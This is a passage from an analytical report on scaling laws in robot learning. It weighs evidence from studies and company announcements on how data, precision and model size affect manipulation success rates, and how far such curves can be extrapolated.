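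Lin and colleagues also used their law to forecast that the mouse policy would need 1,191 place-object pairs to reach a score of 0.99 in new places, but they left testing this to future work. Their largest training set had 32 pairs, so the forecast extends the curve 37-fold.

The measured points give some reason for doubt. According to the fitted law, doubling the number of pairs cuts the shortfall by 38%, but between 16 and 32 pairs it fell by 62%, from 0.21 to 0.08. If it kept falling at that pace, about 140 pairs would be enough to reach 0.01. But if there is an error floor above 0.01, no number of pairs would be enough. Lin and colleagues recognised that a floor probably exists, but their six points were too few to justify fitting a third constant.

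### Fitting a curve to a score with limits

*Choose What to Manipulate* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined the shape of the curve more closely. The robot had to handle one particular object among similar ones, such as a certain drink on a crowded shelf. The researchers drew a box around the target in the camera image instead of relying on a written instruction. When the task was to throw away rubbish among distracting objects of similar texture, the policy using the box scored 90% on average, compared with 48% for a policy that read text but had the same training data and basic design.

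The researchers collected 1,600 demonstrations for each of four real-world tasks. For two of the tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching a drink, they studied how performance changed with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 kinds of training object. For this, they trained 76 policies and tested them on 16 unfamiliar objects in a new place, with 30 attempts per object. For all but the largest set, they repeated the training with five random choices of objects to see how much the results depended on which objects were chosen.

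A power law fitted to the shortfall gave exponents of 0.76 for rubbish and 0.72 for drinks, close to the 0.70 for objects in Lin and colleagues' data. But the points bent away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. Wu and colleagues compared four formulas, and an exponential curve fitted best on both tasks, explaining 99.4% of the variation for rubbish and 99.9% for drinks. The power law explained 94.4% for rubbish and 99.2% for drinks.

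Wu and colleagues attribute the bend to the score's limit of 100%. That can't be the whole explanation, because a power law for the shortfall also approaches 100% without passing it. The score's lower limit of zero probably matters too. It keeps the shortfall from exceeding 1, and a policy that fails almost completely with one object may fail almost completely with two. In Lin and colleagues' mouse data, for example, the shortfall fell only from 0.88 to 0.85 between one pair and two, then fell faster and faster.

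The formulas diverge beyond 16 objects. An exponential curve soon brings the shortfall close to zero, a power law takes much longer, and a saturating curve with a floor never gets that close. Wu and colleagues chose a bounded formula because it better matches the diminishing returns they measured, but five dataset sizes are too few to show how close to perfect a policy would eventually get.

Even if the power law were right, its exponent would be uncertain. For rubbish, the exponent's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.99. Cutting the shortfall tenfold would take about 10 times as many objects if the exponent were 0.99, and 77 times as many if it were 0.53.

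The number of objects is also an imperfect measure of variety. When the team trained 20 policies on different random sets of eight objects, the results varied considerably. Sets with more varied shapes worked markedly better for rubbish, which comes in many shapes, but shape made much less difference for drinks. The team recommends about 16 kinds of object with roughly 50 demonstrations each, which is somewhat similar to Lin and colleagues' recipe, and reports success rates of 87% to 92% on the four tasks.

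### What it costs to tighten the tolerance

A policy can fold towels in new places without being precise. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many demonstrations a robot needs as the tolerance gets tighter. They ran all their experiments in simulation, using three tasks:

- In peg insertion, an arm puts a square peg into a square hole. The tolerance P is the clearance between them, from 10 millimetres down to 4.
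- In stacking, an arm balances one slender block on another. P is half the width of the base, over the same range.
- In ball rolling, an arm rolls a ball into a distant circle. P is the circle's radius, from 200 millimetres down to 35.

The demonstrations for the first two tasks came from scripts given the exact position of every object, and those for ball rolling came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The team trained over 100 policies on datasets of different sizes, for example from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, and tested each in batches of 100 attempts.

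At any one tolerance, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations N:

1 − S = B·N^(−α)

Here S is the success rate and B is a constant. The exponent α fell as the tolerance tightened. For peg insertion, it fell from 0.72 at 10 millimetres to 0.19 at 4 millimetres. Halving the failure rate therefore took 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres and 38 times as many at 4 millimetres. The exponent also fell from 0.26 to 0.06 for stacking and from 0.50 to 0.07 for ball rolling.

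These results can be reconciled with Lin and colleagues' finding that repeated demonstrations soon stopped helping. Xu and colleagues tested their policies in the same simulated setting they trained in. They also randomised the positions, angles and sizes of the objects, so each new peg-insertion demonstration added some of the variety in the test.

The second law gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed success rate:

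log₂ N = m/(P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the task and the success rate. The limit c is the tolerance at which the required number of demonstrations becomes infinite. According to the law, no amount of data lets the system reach the target success rate at a tolerance of c or tighter. (The logarithm is to base 2, the only base that makes the published constants consistent with one another.)

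For peg insertion at 90% success, the fitted values are m = 28.62, n = 7.42 and c = 2.35 millimetres. With a clearance of 10 millimetres, P − c is 7.65, so log₂ N is 28.62/7.65 + 7.42 = 11.16, and N is about 2,300. With a clearance of 5 millimetres, P − c is 2.65, so log₂ N is 18.22, and N is about 300,000. Halving the clearance in this case requires about 130 times as much data. The table lists the results for other clearances and for 50% success.

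| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

At half a minute each, 28 million demonstrations would take more than 26 years of continuous recording. The more precision a task requires, the more data it takes to improve reliability, and vice versa. Going from 50% to 90% success takes about five times as much data at a precision of 10 millimetres, but nearly 4,000 times as much at 4 millimetres.

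The larger numbers in the table are extrapolations. If the biggest dataset had about 2,000 demonstrations, the figure for 4 millimetres is about 14,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues calculated many of the demonstration counts needed for 90% success by extending the first law, rather than measuring them, and then fitted the second law to the results. The second law's almost perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that 28 million demonstrations would be enough. Each point also comes from a single training run, and the team averaged the three best success rates measured during training, which makes every policy look somewhat better than it would on a fresh test.

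What seems more secure is that tight tolerances quickly make data collection a poor way to improve. The team lowered the limit c much more cheaply by changing other parts of the system:

| System for peg insertion | Limit c |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.35 mm |
| Without the camera on the wrist | 3.85 mm |
| With more direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| With less variation in the objects | 1.00 mm |

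Surprisingly, the policy learned less well from the original script's demonstrations than from those of the more direct script. The original script paused at the hole to correct its alignment and succeeded about 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. The more direct script went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the team kept only the successful attempts. The pauses probably made learning harder because the camera images look much the same before and after a correction, so the policy can't tell which movement should come next.

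Network size can also matter. In ball rolling, performance didn't improve regularly with more data until the team enlarged the network. A power law then fitted the results almost perfectly. A developer who tried only the smaller network might have concluded that more data didn't help.

A clearance of several millimetres is large by factory standards. Xu and colleagues have not yet tested their laws on a physical robot, where slipping and sensor errors could raise the limit.

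### How much the curve differs between tasks

Other studies confirm that the same number of demonstrations can raise success much more on one task than on another. *SuperSuit* (2026) tested a wearable device that records demonstrations without a robot. The researchers combined ten teleoperated demonstrations with up to 400 from the device.

| Demonstrations from the device | Picking and placing | Collecting blocks | Stacking crates |
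|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 65% | 25% | 15% |
| 100 | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| 200 | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| 400 | 100% | 75% | 65% |

Picking and placing succeeded every time in these tests after 200 demonstrations, while stacking crates still failed in about a third of attempts after 400. A power law never reaches zero failures, so it can't describe the pick-and-place curve exactly.

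Success may also rise steadily with more demonstrations under one condition but not under another. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), success at an insertion task was 27% after training on 50 demonstrations, 44% after 100, and 100% after 297. When the robot had to work at double speed, success was not strongly associated with the number of demonstrations, even though every training set covered the full range of demonstrated speeds.

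*RoboManipBaselines* (2025) compared three kinds of policy on five simulated tasks and found that, for many combinations of policy and task, success did not rise steadily with more demonstrations and sometimes fell. The researchers suggest that a small dataset may be enough for a single task, and that the extra variation in a larger one doesn't necessarily help. Some variation is still useful, since demonstrations in new places prepare a policy for a test in new places, but differences between two operators' habits may only make the right action less clear.

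*HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) compared many more tasks in simulation, all involving robot hands with fingers. Fifty of the tasks had 46 to 463 training demonstrations each. The best policy trained on all fifty tasks succeeded in 29% of attempts, and tool use and precise fitting remained almost unsolved. Success rates still differed between types of skill after the team adjusted for the number and length of the demonstrations, so some tasks were hard for reasons other than a shortage of examples.

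### Pooling results from hundreds of papers

For their pooled analysis, Sartor and Thompson searched papers on large robot models and on language models used in robotics for experiments that varied data, model size or compute and reported success rates. They fitted a separate power law to each experiment with at least three data points, then averaged the exponents.

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* covers 327 papers, up from 198 in the first version in 2024, but only 13% of the 327 include any experiment on scale. Between the two versions, the number of fits rose from 98 to 131, while the average data exponent rose only from 0.27 to 0.28 and the median stayed at 0.22.

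At the median exponent, halving failures would take about 24 times as much data. The average exponent was 0.39 under familiar conditions and 0.16 under unfamiliar ones, which implies that halving failures would take about six times as much data in the first case and nearly 90 times as much in the second. This gap makes sense, but it rests on 15 fits for familiar conditions and 27 for unfamiliar ones. Excluding the poorest fits, as in the first version, raised the average for unfamiliar conditions to 0.21.

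Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot performance improves notably faster with scale than language performance does. Their evidence is weak, because the robot exponents describe success at tasks while the language exponents describe errors in predicting text. The experiments they pooled also measure data in different units, and all 24 fits for compute come from a single paper.

The selection of results may make progress look more regular than it is. Researchers are more likely to publish a scaling experiment if the larger dataset helped. The later version leaves out fits with exponents outside 0 to 1, which excludes experiments where more data made a robot worse, as sometimes happened in *RoboManipBaselines*. It also excludes unusually fast improvements, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear. Many experiments have only a few data points, so a close fit is weak evidence of a regular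 trend.

An average exponent would be hard to use even if every fit were accurate. For peg insertion, Xu and colleagues found exponents of 0.72 and 0.19 at the two ends of their range of clearances. The average is about 0.46, which implies that halving the failure rate takes 4.6 times as much data. The separate exponents imply 2.6 times and 38 times, so a developer who relied on the average would collect too much data in one case and far too little in the other. These two results come from the same robot and task, with only the clearance changed. The experiments that Sartor and Thompson pooled differ in much more.

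### Which exponents carry over to a new task

The exponent of about 0.7 for adding new objects is the best candidate for a value that holds across tasks. Lin and colleagues found it in two tasks, and Wu and colleagues, a separate team that chose the target differently, found it in two more. But all four tasks used a simple gripper, data collected with handheld grippers and a similar type of policy, and none required high precision. The much lower exponent for prosthetic grasping suggests that 0.7 doesn't apply to grasping in general.

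The exponent for new places differed by nearly a factor of two between pouring and placing a mouse, even with the same team and robot. The exponent for extra demonstrations is the least transferable, since it ranged from 0.06 to 0.72 across Xu and colleagues' tasks and tolerances. Developers therefore can't use a published exponent to budget for a new task. They would have to train several policies on their own task and measure the curve at the tolerance they need.

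The practical advice applies to other settings better than the exact numbers do. Collecting data in more places is usually a better use of time than repeating a task in the same place, and for precise work it helps to improve the cameras and demonstrations before collecting more data. These rules can't be used to predict how a robot will perform on a task it wasn't trained on, because each law here describes a single task. If each task took 1,600 demonstrations, a thousand tasks would take 1.6 million, unless training on some tasks reduced the number needed for others.

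*Teach and Grow* proposes one way to reduce the teaching needed for each new task without retraining. An agent built on the language model GPT-6 Astra turns a few demonstrations into a skill that it can store and reuse. The researchers suggest that the teaching needed per task will fall as a power law towards a floor, but this is still a hypothesis. The more common approach is to pretrain one large policy on many tasks and hope that each new task needs fewer demonstrations.

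## Whether large pretrained models turn more data into more success on real robots

Large pretrained models learn new tasks from fewer demonstrations, and in most published tests, more pretraining data has led to more success on real robots. The size of the gain is harder to forecast. Developers have published smooth curves for prediction error, but usually only three to five data points for success on real robots, often without reporting how many attempts each one is based on.

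### How developers train a vision-language-action model

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a typical model. The larger part of the model is Qwen3-VL, a network pretrained on images and text, which takes in the camera images and a written instruction. A smaller network uses Qwen3-VL's internal representation of the scene and the current state of the robot's body to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements.

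The smaller network learns by a method called flow matching. The training software takes a recorded chunk a and mixes it with random noise ε:

a_τ = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε

The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the recorded movement at τ = 1. As τ increases, the mixture changes at the rate a − ε. The network sees the mixture, the scene and the instruction, and learns to predict that rate:

minimise ‖v(a_τ, τ, scene, instruction) − (a − ε)‖²

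Here v is the network's prediction. On the robot, the software starts from random noise and turns it into a movement by taking five steps in the predicted direction. Because the noise differs each time, the same scene can lead to different movements. This helps when half the people in the recordings reached around a bottle to the left and half to the right, because a network that output the average of the two movements would make the robot hit the bottle.

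Xiaomi pretrained the policy on more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data. Another AI model described how the scene changed in each clip, and the policy learned to predict movements that would produce that change. Post-training used about 10,000 hours of recordings, mostly from real robots, with instructions a person might give, such as to put a pillow on the sofa. This stage taught the policy to move robot arms instead of a handheld gripper.

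### Why small prediction errors can compound

During training, every image comes from a recording, so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next image. A test on such recordings is called open-loop. On a robot, each movement changes what the camera sees next, which makes the test closed-loop. If the gripper drifts left of every path people demonstrated, the policy receives an image unlike its training data. It may then make a larger error and drift further.

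A simple calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the policy chooses wrongly in 0.1% of familiar situations. On recordings, it makes 0.1 wrong choices per 100 steps. On the robot, suppose it never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at step 1 then spoils all 100 steps, and a mistake at step 60 spoils 41. With error rate ε and T steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly

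ε·T·(T + 1)/2 = 0.001 × 5,050 ≈ 5

That is 50 times as many as on the recordings, and doubling the length of the task would roughly quadruple that number. A policy that recovers within a few steps avoids most of this growth, so two policies with the same prediction error can succeed at very different rates if one recovers better.

Action chunks help by reducing the number of decisions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team used a policy that predicts 16 movements at a time. The robot carries out eight of them, at ten per second, before the policy processes new observations. But the robot can't react to a slipping object during those 0.8 seconds.

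### Evidence from games and driving

Researchers can test the link between prediction error and success more cheaply in video games than on robots. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat game. They trained some networks to predict a player's next action and others, called world models, to predict the next image. Prediction error followed power laws like those for language models. The team also found power laws for world models trained on 14 days of robot-arm recordings.

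The best way to divide compute between model size and dataset size depended on the task and the network's design. The table shows how much each should grow when compute increases tenfold.

| What the network predicts | How it receives each image | Model growth | Data growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image | 256 pieces | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Next image | 540 pieces | 4.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Player's action | 540 pieces | 2.1 times | 4.8 times |
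| Player's action | One summary | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |

The last two rows differ partly because the exponents were fitted with different methods. When Pearce and colleagues used the same method for both, the exponents for model size were 0.32 and 0.47, instead of 0.32 and 0.66. Even so, a robot developer who copied another team's balance of model size and data could waste much of the budget.

The team tested its forecasts by training a world model with ten times as much compute as any run used to make them. The best model and dataset sizes agreed well with the forecasts. The team did not run this test for networks that predict actions, which are closer to robot policies.

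Lower prediction error also went with higher scores. Pearce and colleagues reanalysed results from *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) and found correlations stronger than −0.94 between error and score in every game. The earlier study also forecast how much training an agent would need in the game NetHack, and the trained agents reached the predicted error or score. That comes close to the forecast a roboticist wants, but these games award points throughout play, so small improvements show up in the score, whereas a robot that drops a cup just short of the shelf has failed the task.

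Pearce and colleagues suggest that roboticists have often found a weaker link because robot datasets are small, so developers train on the same recordings many times and a network can start memorising them. In the game experiments, the networks saw each recording only once. Robot developers still face this problem. When Xiaomi pretrained on 2,500 or 5,000 hours of data, error on held-back recordings fell at first and then rose.

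The most careful closed-loop evidence comes from self-driving cars. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of human driving to predict the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Error fell as a power law in compute, and adding an error floor made the curve fit significantly better. At each compute budget, the best model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same budget.

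The team then gave the models a route and let them drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. Ten times a second, the software sampled 128 possible paths and picked one to follow. A run failed if the car caused a collision or drove a significantly longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as compute increased, along a curve similar to the one for prediction error.

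Earlier driving studies had found that open-loop results predicted closed-loop results poorly. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared different designs, whereas their own study changed only the scale of a single design. Prediction error may therefore be a reliable guide to how a bigger version of the same model will perform, but not to which of two designs is better.

Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* concludes that more data and compute can improve real-world driving, but the study did not test its models on roads. Driving is also easier than manipulation in some ways. The models received the positions of other road users from separate software, and a driver tries to avoid contact, whereas a robot hand has to touch objects to move them.

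### GEN-0 and the missing exponent

GEN-0 was the first large commercial attempt to show the same pattern for manipulation. Generalist AI trained it on 270,000 hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices, with no robot data. The company first compared models of different sizes. Those with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

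The company then took models pretrained on different amounts of data and post-trained each on 16 sets of tasks, ranging from building with Lego to packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on all 16. Generalist AI fitted its power law to these errors and used it to estimate the error on sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes after pretraining on a billion recorded movements. It did not report testing that estimate.

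More pretraining also raised the success rate on real robots. The evaluators compared policies without knowing which was which, because someone who expects one policy to win could unintentionally set up the scene in its favour. The best policies used both the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of task-specific recordings, and some reached a peak success rate of 99%.

Generalist AI's announcement doesn't give outsiders enough information to check or use its scaling law. The company did not state the fitted exponent or the number of attempts on each task, and it gave compute only as a fraction of what its largest model used. The results are good evidence that more data helped, but without the exponent, outsiders can't tell whether halving the error takes ten times as much data or a thousand times.

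The company's own experiments also show that prediction error alone is not enough to choose a pretrained model. Models it pretrained on eight datasets differed by less than 5% in prediction error on dexterous tasks. It therefore used a second measure, reverse KL divergence, which rises when a policy produces movements unlike the recorded ones. Models that scored low on both measures tended to do best after further imitation learning. Models with high prediction error and low divergence could be better starting points for reinforcement learning, because they kept several ways of doing a task.

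### Why GEN-1's gain is not a measure of scale

In April 2026, Generalist AI introduced GEN-1 and reported these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The policy in the "no pretraining" column was a version of GEN-0 that learned each task from scratch, so comparing it with GEN-0 isolates the effect of pretraining fairly well. The effect is large. But the comparison is between 270,000 hours of pretraining data and none, so it is only weak evidence of how much another 270,000 hours would help.

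GEN-1 differed from GEN-0 in many ways at once. Generalist AI expanded the dataset to more than 500,000 hours and used more compute. It also improved its pretraining and post-training methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. The company describes GEN-1 as a system and not just a model.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra data played a minor part. Average failure fell from 36% to 1%, while the data grew about 1.9-fold. If data alone had caused this drop, the exponent would have to be about 5.8. In the single-task studies, the exponents for new objects were about 0.7. With that exponent, 1.9 times the data would have cut failure only to about 23%. The other changes, including the extra compute, must explain most of the improvement, unless large models follow a completely different law.

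Each GEN-1 result required about an hour of robot data, and in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 using a tenth of the task-specific data. But Generalist AI says some other tasks did not reach 99%, so the three tasks in the table are not a representative sample. The company's videos of long uninterrupted runs are evidence about reliability, but they can't be used to determine which of the changes produced it.

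The next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task after a single demonstration, with no further training. IoT Tech News reports an average success rate of 59% over ten tasks. This lower rate doesn't indicate a decline from GEN-1's 99%, because GEN-1.5 had far less preparation for each task. But because of that difference, the results from Generalist AI's three models can't yet be plotted on a single curve.

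### Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in unfamiliar places

A July 2026 experiment by Xiaomi is more useful because it changed one thing at a time. The researchers pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on different portions of a 20,000-hour dataset, then gave every version the same post-training. They tested each version on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The post-training data included these tasks, but the test locations and objects were new.

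| Pretraining data | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The result for 5,000 hours was between 53% and 69%. The policy without action pretraining still started from a model trained on images and text, so its 26% reflects what that training and the post-training achieved without action pretraining. It failed every attempt at storing shoes, while the policy with 20,000 hours succeeded in 75% of attempts.

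The researchers also varied model size, using all 20,000 hours each time. Success was 61% with 2.6 billion parameters, 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion.

The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* draws a conclusion from these results that holds for prediction error but is doubtful for success. Prediction errors were fairly similar across the three model sizes and differed more between datasets. On real robots, though, the first doubling of model size cut failures by 36% and the second by 16%, while doubling the data cut them by about 19% on average. Model size therefore mattered at least as much as data per doubling, and a forecast of success based on prediction error alone would have underestimated the larger models.

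Xiaomi (2026) says success rose "steadily and predictably". It did rise at every step, but the company published no formula for the increase and no forecast that it later checked. Under the four meanings of "predictable" set out earlier, this is weaker than even a fitted curve, though it concerns the outcome that matters most.

Xiaomi also does not report how many attempts are behind these percentages in the scaling experiment, though it states that it ran ten per task in separate tests on new tasks. The success rates for storing shoes (58%, 75% and 92% across the three model sizes) match 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12 attempts, but larger numbers of attempts would fit too. If each policy had 50 attempts in all, a measured 75% would be compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 85%, and the gain from 69% to 75% would amount to three more successes.

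### How much data 99% success might take

Xiaomi's results allow a rough estimate of what high reliability would cost if developers relied on pretraining data alone. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, the data doubled three times and failure fell from 47% to 25%. Each doubling therefore multiplied failure by

(25/47)^(1/3) ≈ 0.81

The failure rate fell by 19% per doubling of data, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. At that rate, cutting failure from 25% to 1%, a 25-fold reduction, would take ln 25 / −ln 0.81 ≈ 15.3 doublings, or about 40,000 times as much data. Using only the last doubling, when failure fell from 31% to 25%, the estimate is about 32,000 times as much.

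| Target success rate | Data compared with 20,000 hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 times | 42,000 |
| 90% | 20 times | 410,000 |
| 95% | 200 times | 4 million |
| 99% | 40,000 times | 800 million |

By this estimate, 90% success is achievable, since Generalist AI already has more than 400,000 hours of recordings. Reaching 99% would take more than 90,000 years of recordings. There are good reasons to treat the table as an illustration rather than a forecast.

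The biggest problem is that small errors in the measured success rates greatly change the estimate of how much data is needed. If the true success rate at 20,000 hours were 80% instead of 75%, with the other end of the curve unchanged, reaching 99% would take only about 1,500 times as much data. If the true rate were 70%, it would take about 7 million times as much. With so few attempts, all three rates are plausible.

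The power law is also an assumption, since an error floor could make 99% unreachable. On the other hand, developers would not hold everything else fixed while collecting 800 million hours. They could use a larger model, collect more post-training data or let the robot practise. GEN-1 reached 99% on three tasks with about half a million hours, though it had task-specific training and did not have to work in unfamiliar homes.

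The estimate suggests that adding more of the same pretraining data is probably not a good way to reach 99% success. This fits the earlier finding that, on precise insertion tasks, better cameras and demonstrations produced gains that more data could not.

### Learning new tasks from fewer demonstrations

Pretraining helps more reliably when developers then train the model on a particular task. The best-controlled evidence comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It ran 1,800 blind trials on real robots, with 50 per task for each policy and condition. Evaluators matched every object's starting position to a reference image and tested the policies in random order.

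After further training on a single task, the pretrained policies did better on average than policies trained only on that task, both for tasks in the pretraining data and for new ones. On one new task, setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy trained on 15% of the demonstrations got further than a single-task policy trained on all of them. In simulation, the pretrained policies needed less than 30% as many demonstrations as single-task policies to reach the same performance.

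The results for individual tasks were less consistent. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, a policy that was pretrained and then trained on the task succeeded in only 34% of attempts, substantially less often than the single-task policy. In almost half the attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. Without task-specific training, the pretrained policy did worse than single-task policies on the real robots under ordinary conditions. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have contributed.

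The team pretrained policies on a quarter, half and all of its own tasks, and on all of them plus public datasets. It then tested the policies on five new simulated tasks, with 200 attempts at each. When the policies had 15% of the task-specific demonstrations, every increase in pretraining data brought a statistically clear improvement. With plenty of task-specific demonstrations, a smaller pretraining dataset might be enough.

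The team says performance "predictably increases", but it fitted no formula. Full successes were too rare to tell the policies apart, so the team measured how many steps of each task the robot completed. The statistics also leave out variation between training runs. This is still stronger evidence than the companies' announcements, because the number of attempts behind each figure is public.

Xiaomi's tests on new tasks also show a benefit. After training on an average of less than ten hours of demonstrations per task, its model succeeded in 75% of attempts at packing a phone, refilling a printer, loading laundry and packing a box. π0.5, a model from the US company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 40% with the same data. With four times as many demonstrations, Xiaomi's model reached 85%, although its success rate with the printer fell from 70% to 60%, a difference of one attempt in ten.

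A larger pretrained model can also reduce the need for demonstrations. *ScaleVLA* (2026) compared policies built on pretrained models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. In one simulated set of tasks, with five demonstrations per task, success rose from 39% with the smallest model to 77% with the largest. The gap generally narrowed with more demonstrations. The benefit came from what the larger models had learned before training on robot data, so it isn't a scaling law for robot data.

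### Human video and conflicting curves

In 2026 several groups replaced most of their robot and gripper recordings with video filmed from a person's point of view. In *EgoScale* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA pretrained a policy for robot hands on 20,854 hours of this video. Prediction error fell by a constant amount each time the data doubled, and the error correlated strongly with performance on a real robot. NVIDIA reports that the full method raised the average success rate by 54% compared with no pretraining.

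Other groups have found similar error curves. In *HumanScale* (2026), error on robot recordings fell steadily as human video increased from 100 to 5,000 hours. *UniWAM* (2026) combined human and robot recordings and found that lower prediction error was associated with more success on real robots. But adding human video helped only once the dataset reached 1,000 hours, so a smaller pilot study would have found no benefit.

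*LAPT-Scale* (2026) is an important counterexample. The researchers pretrained policies on up to 5,000 hours of human video, kept the robot data fixed, and tested each policy 20 times on each of three real tasks. They labelled the videos either with estimates of how the hands moved or with codes that a network had learned to use for the motion.

| Human video | Success with hand-motion labels | Success with learned codes |
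|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% |
| 1,000 hours | 58% | 63% |
| 3,000 hours | 75% | 80% |
| 5,000 hours | 55% | 85% |

With hand-motion labels, the robot did no better with 5,000 hours of video than with none. On a task with a cup, success rose from 50% to 100% and then fell to 40% as the amount of video increased. The fall from 20 successes in 20 attempts to eight is too large to be chance variation between attempts, though chance variation in training might explain it. With learned codes as labels, success rose with each increase in video. The benefit of more video evidently depends on how developers label it.

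The robotics company Dyna Robotics has tested the widest range of data, from 1,000 to a million hours of human video. Its DYNA-2 model scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on 14 tasks as the data grew tenfold each time, according to topicqueue in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. Dyna Robotics calls this the first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data. The shortfall from a perfect score fell by an average of about 16% with each tenfold increase, whereas Xiaomi's failure rate roughly halved over a similar increase. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but an hour of plain video is probably less useful for training a robot than an hour of gripper recordings.

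DYNA-2's average also hides a jump on one task. Its success at turning a key in a lockbox was 0% at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours, then 90% at a million. No curve fitted to the first three results could have predicted the fourth. The policy may have been improving steadily at each part of the task while its success rate stayed at 0%, as in the earlier 20-step example.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, tested success directly, with 2,500 simulated attempts for each result. They pretrained on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, then gave every policy the same 50 robot demonstrations per task. For their first design, they tested up to 10,000 hours and fitted this formula:

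success = a + b·log₁₀(hours)

Each tenfold increase in video raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points in the scene used for the demonstrations, and 16 points when the background and table surface changed. These gains must eventually shrink, because at the same rate, success in the changed scenes would exceed 100% at a few million hours of video.

With a better design, more video helped mainly when the scene changed. In the familiar training scene, success stayed between 87% and 89% as the video increased from 100 to 50,000 hours, so a test there alone would have shown no benefit. Over the same range, success rose from 49% to 73% with new backgrounds, and from 21.5% to 43% with clutter, changed lighting and different table heights as well.

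These figures are slightly inflated because the team tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best one for each condition. It also used more compute with the larger datasets, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of data. The benefit of longer pretraining also depended on labels. Success with new backgrounds stayed at about 13% when the policy learned only to predict future video, but rose from 30% to 40% over the same period when it also learned to predict hand movements for half the footage.

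Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, making the dataset about four times as large. Average success on 20 real-robot tasks, without training on those tasks, rose from 20% to 30.5%.

Larger datasets also make it harder to show that a test is new to the policy. The Decoder reports that Physical Intelligence drew criticism in April 2026 for presenting its π0.7 model as able to generalise when it may have been recalling similar training data. The Toyota team had trouble finding real tasks that differed meaningfully from those it had collected over several years, and had to design long, complicated ones such as coring and slicing an apple. A developer with 100,000 hours of recordings from homes, shops and factories can check that the test kitchen is new, but would find it much harder to check that nobody in the recordings did nearly the same task in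 a similar kitchen.

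## Whether enough robot data and compute can be supplied

A scaling law can be used to forecast progress only if developers can get the data and compute it requires. Xiaomi's results suggest, as a rough estimate, that reaching 99% success through pretraining alone would take about 800 million hours of recordings. The largest datasets developers have announced hold about a million hours. Developers are growing their datasets mainly by recording people instead of robots, which is cheaper but leaves out some of what a robot may need to know. Compute is a smaller obstacle for now.

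### Five ways to collect data

| Source | What each extra hour requires | Main weakness of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for an hour | Operators are slow and often can't feel the object |
| Handheld grippers and wearables | A person with a device for an hour | The robot still has to adapt the movements to its own body |
| Video of people at work | A camera on someone who is already working | Software has to estimate the hand movements, and the camera doesn't record force |
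| Simulation | Computer time | Simulators get contact, friction and soft materials wrong |
| Deployed robots | A robot with useful work to do | The data mostly cover jobs that robots can already do |

Teleoperation is the most faithful source of data because it records movements the robot actually made. But it is expensive, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. China has still invested heavily in it. Global Times reports that more than 70 robot training grounds were operating there by the end of June 2026, with 46 more planned or under construction. One in Beijing has more than 150 robots and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside partners.

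With handheld grippers and wearables, people can collect data without a robot. They also work faster this way, according to Generalist AI, because they can feel the object and see it clearly. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used over 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data but only about 7,200 hours from Xiaomi's own robots. Describing that many recordings in words would once have required a large number of human annotators, but Xiaomi's software labelled them all in roughly two weeks.

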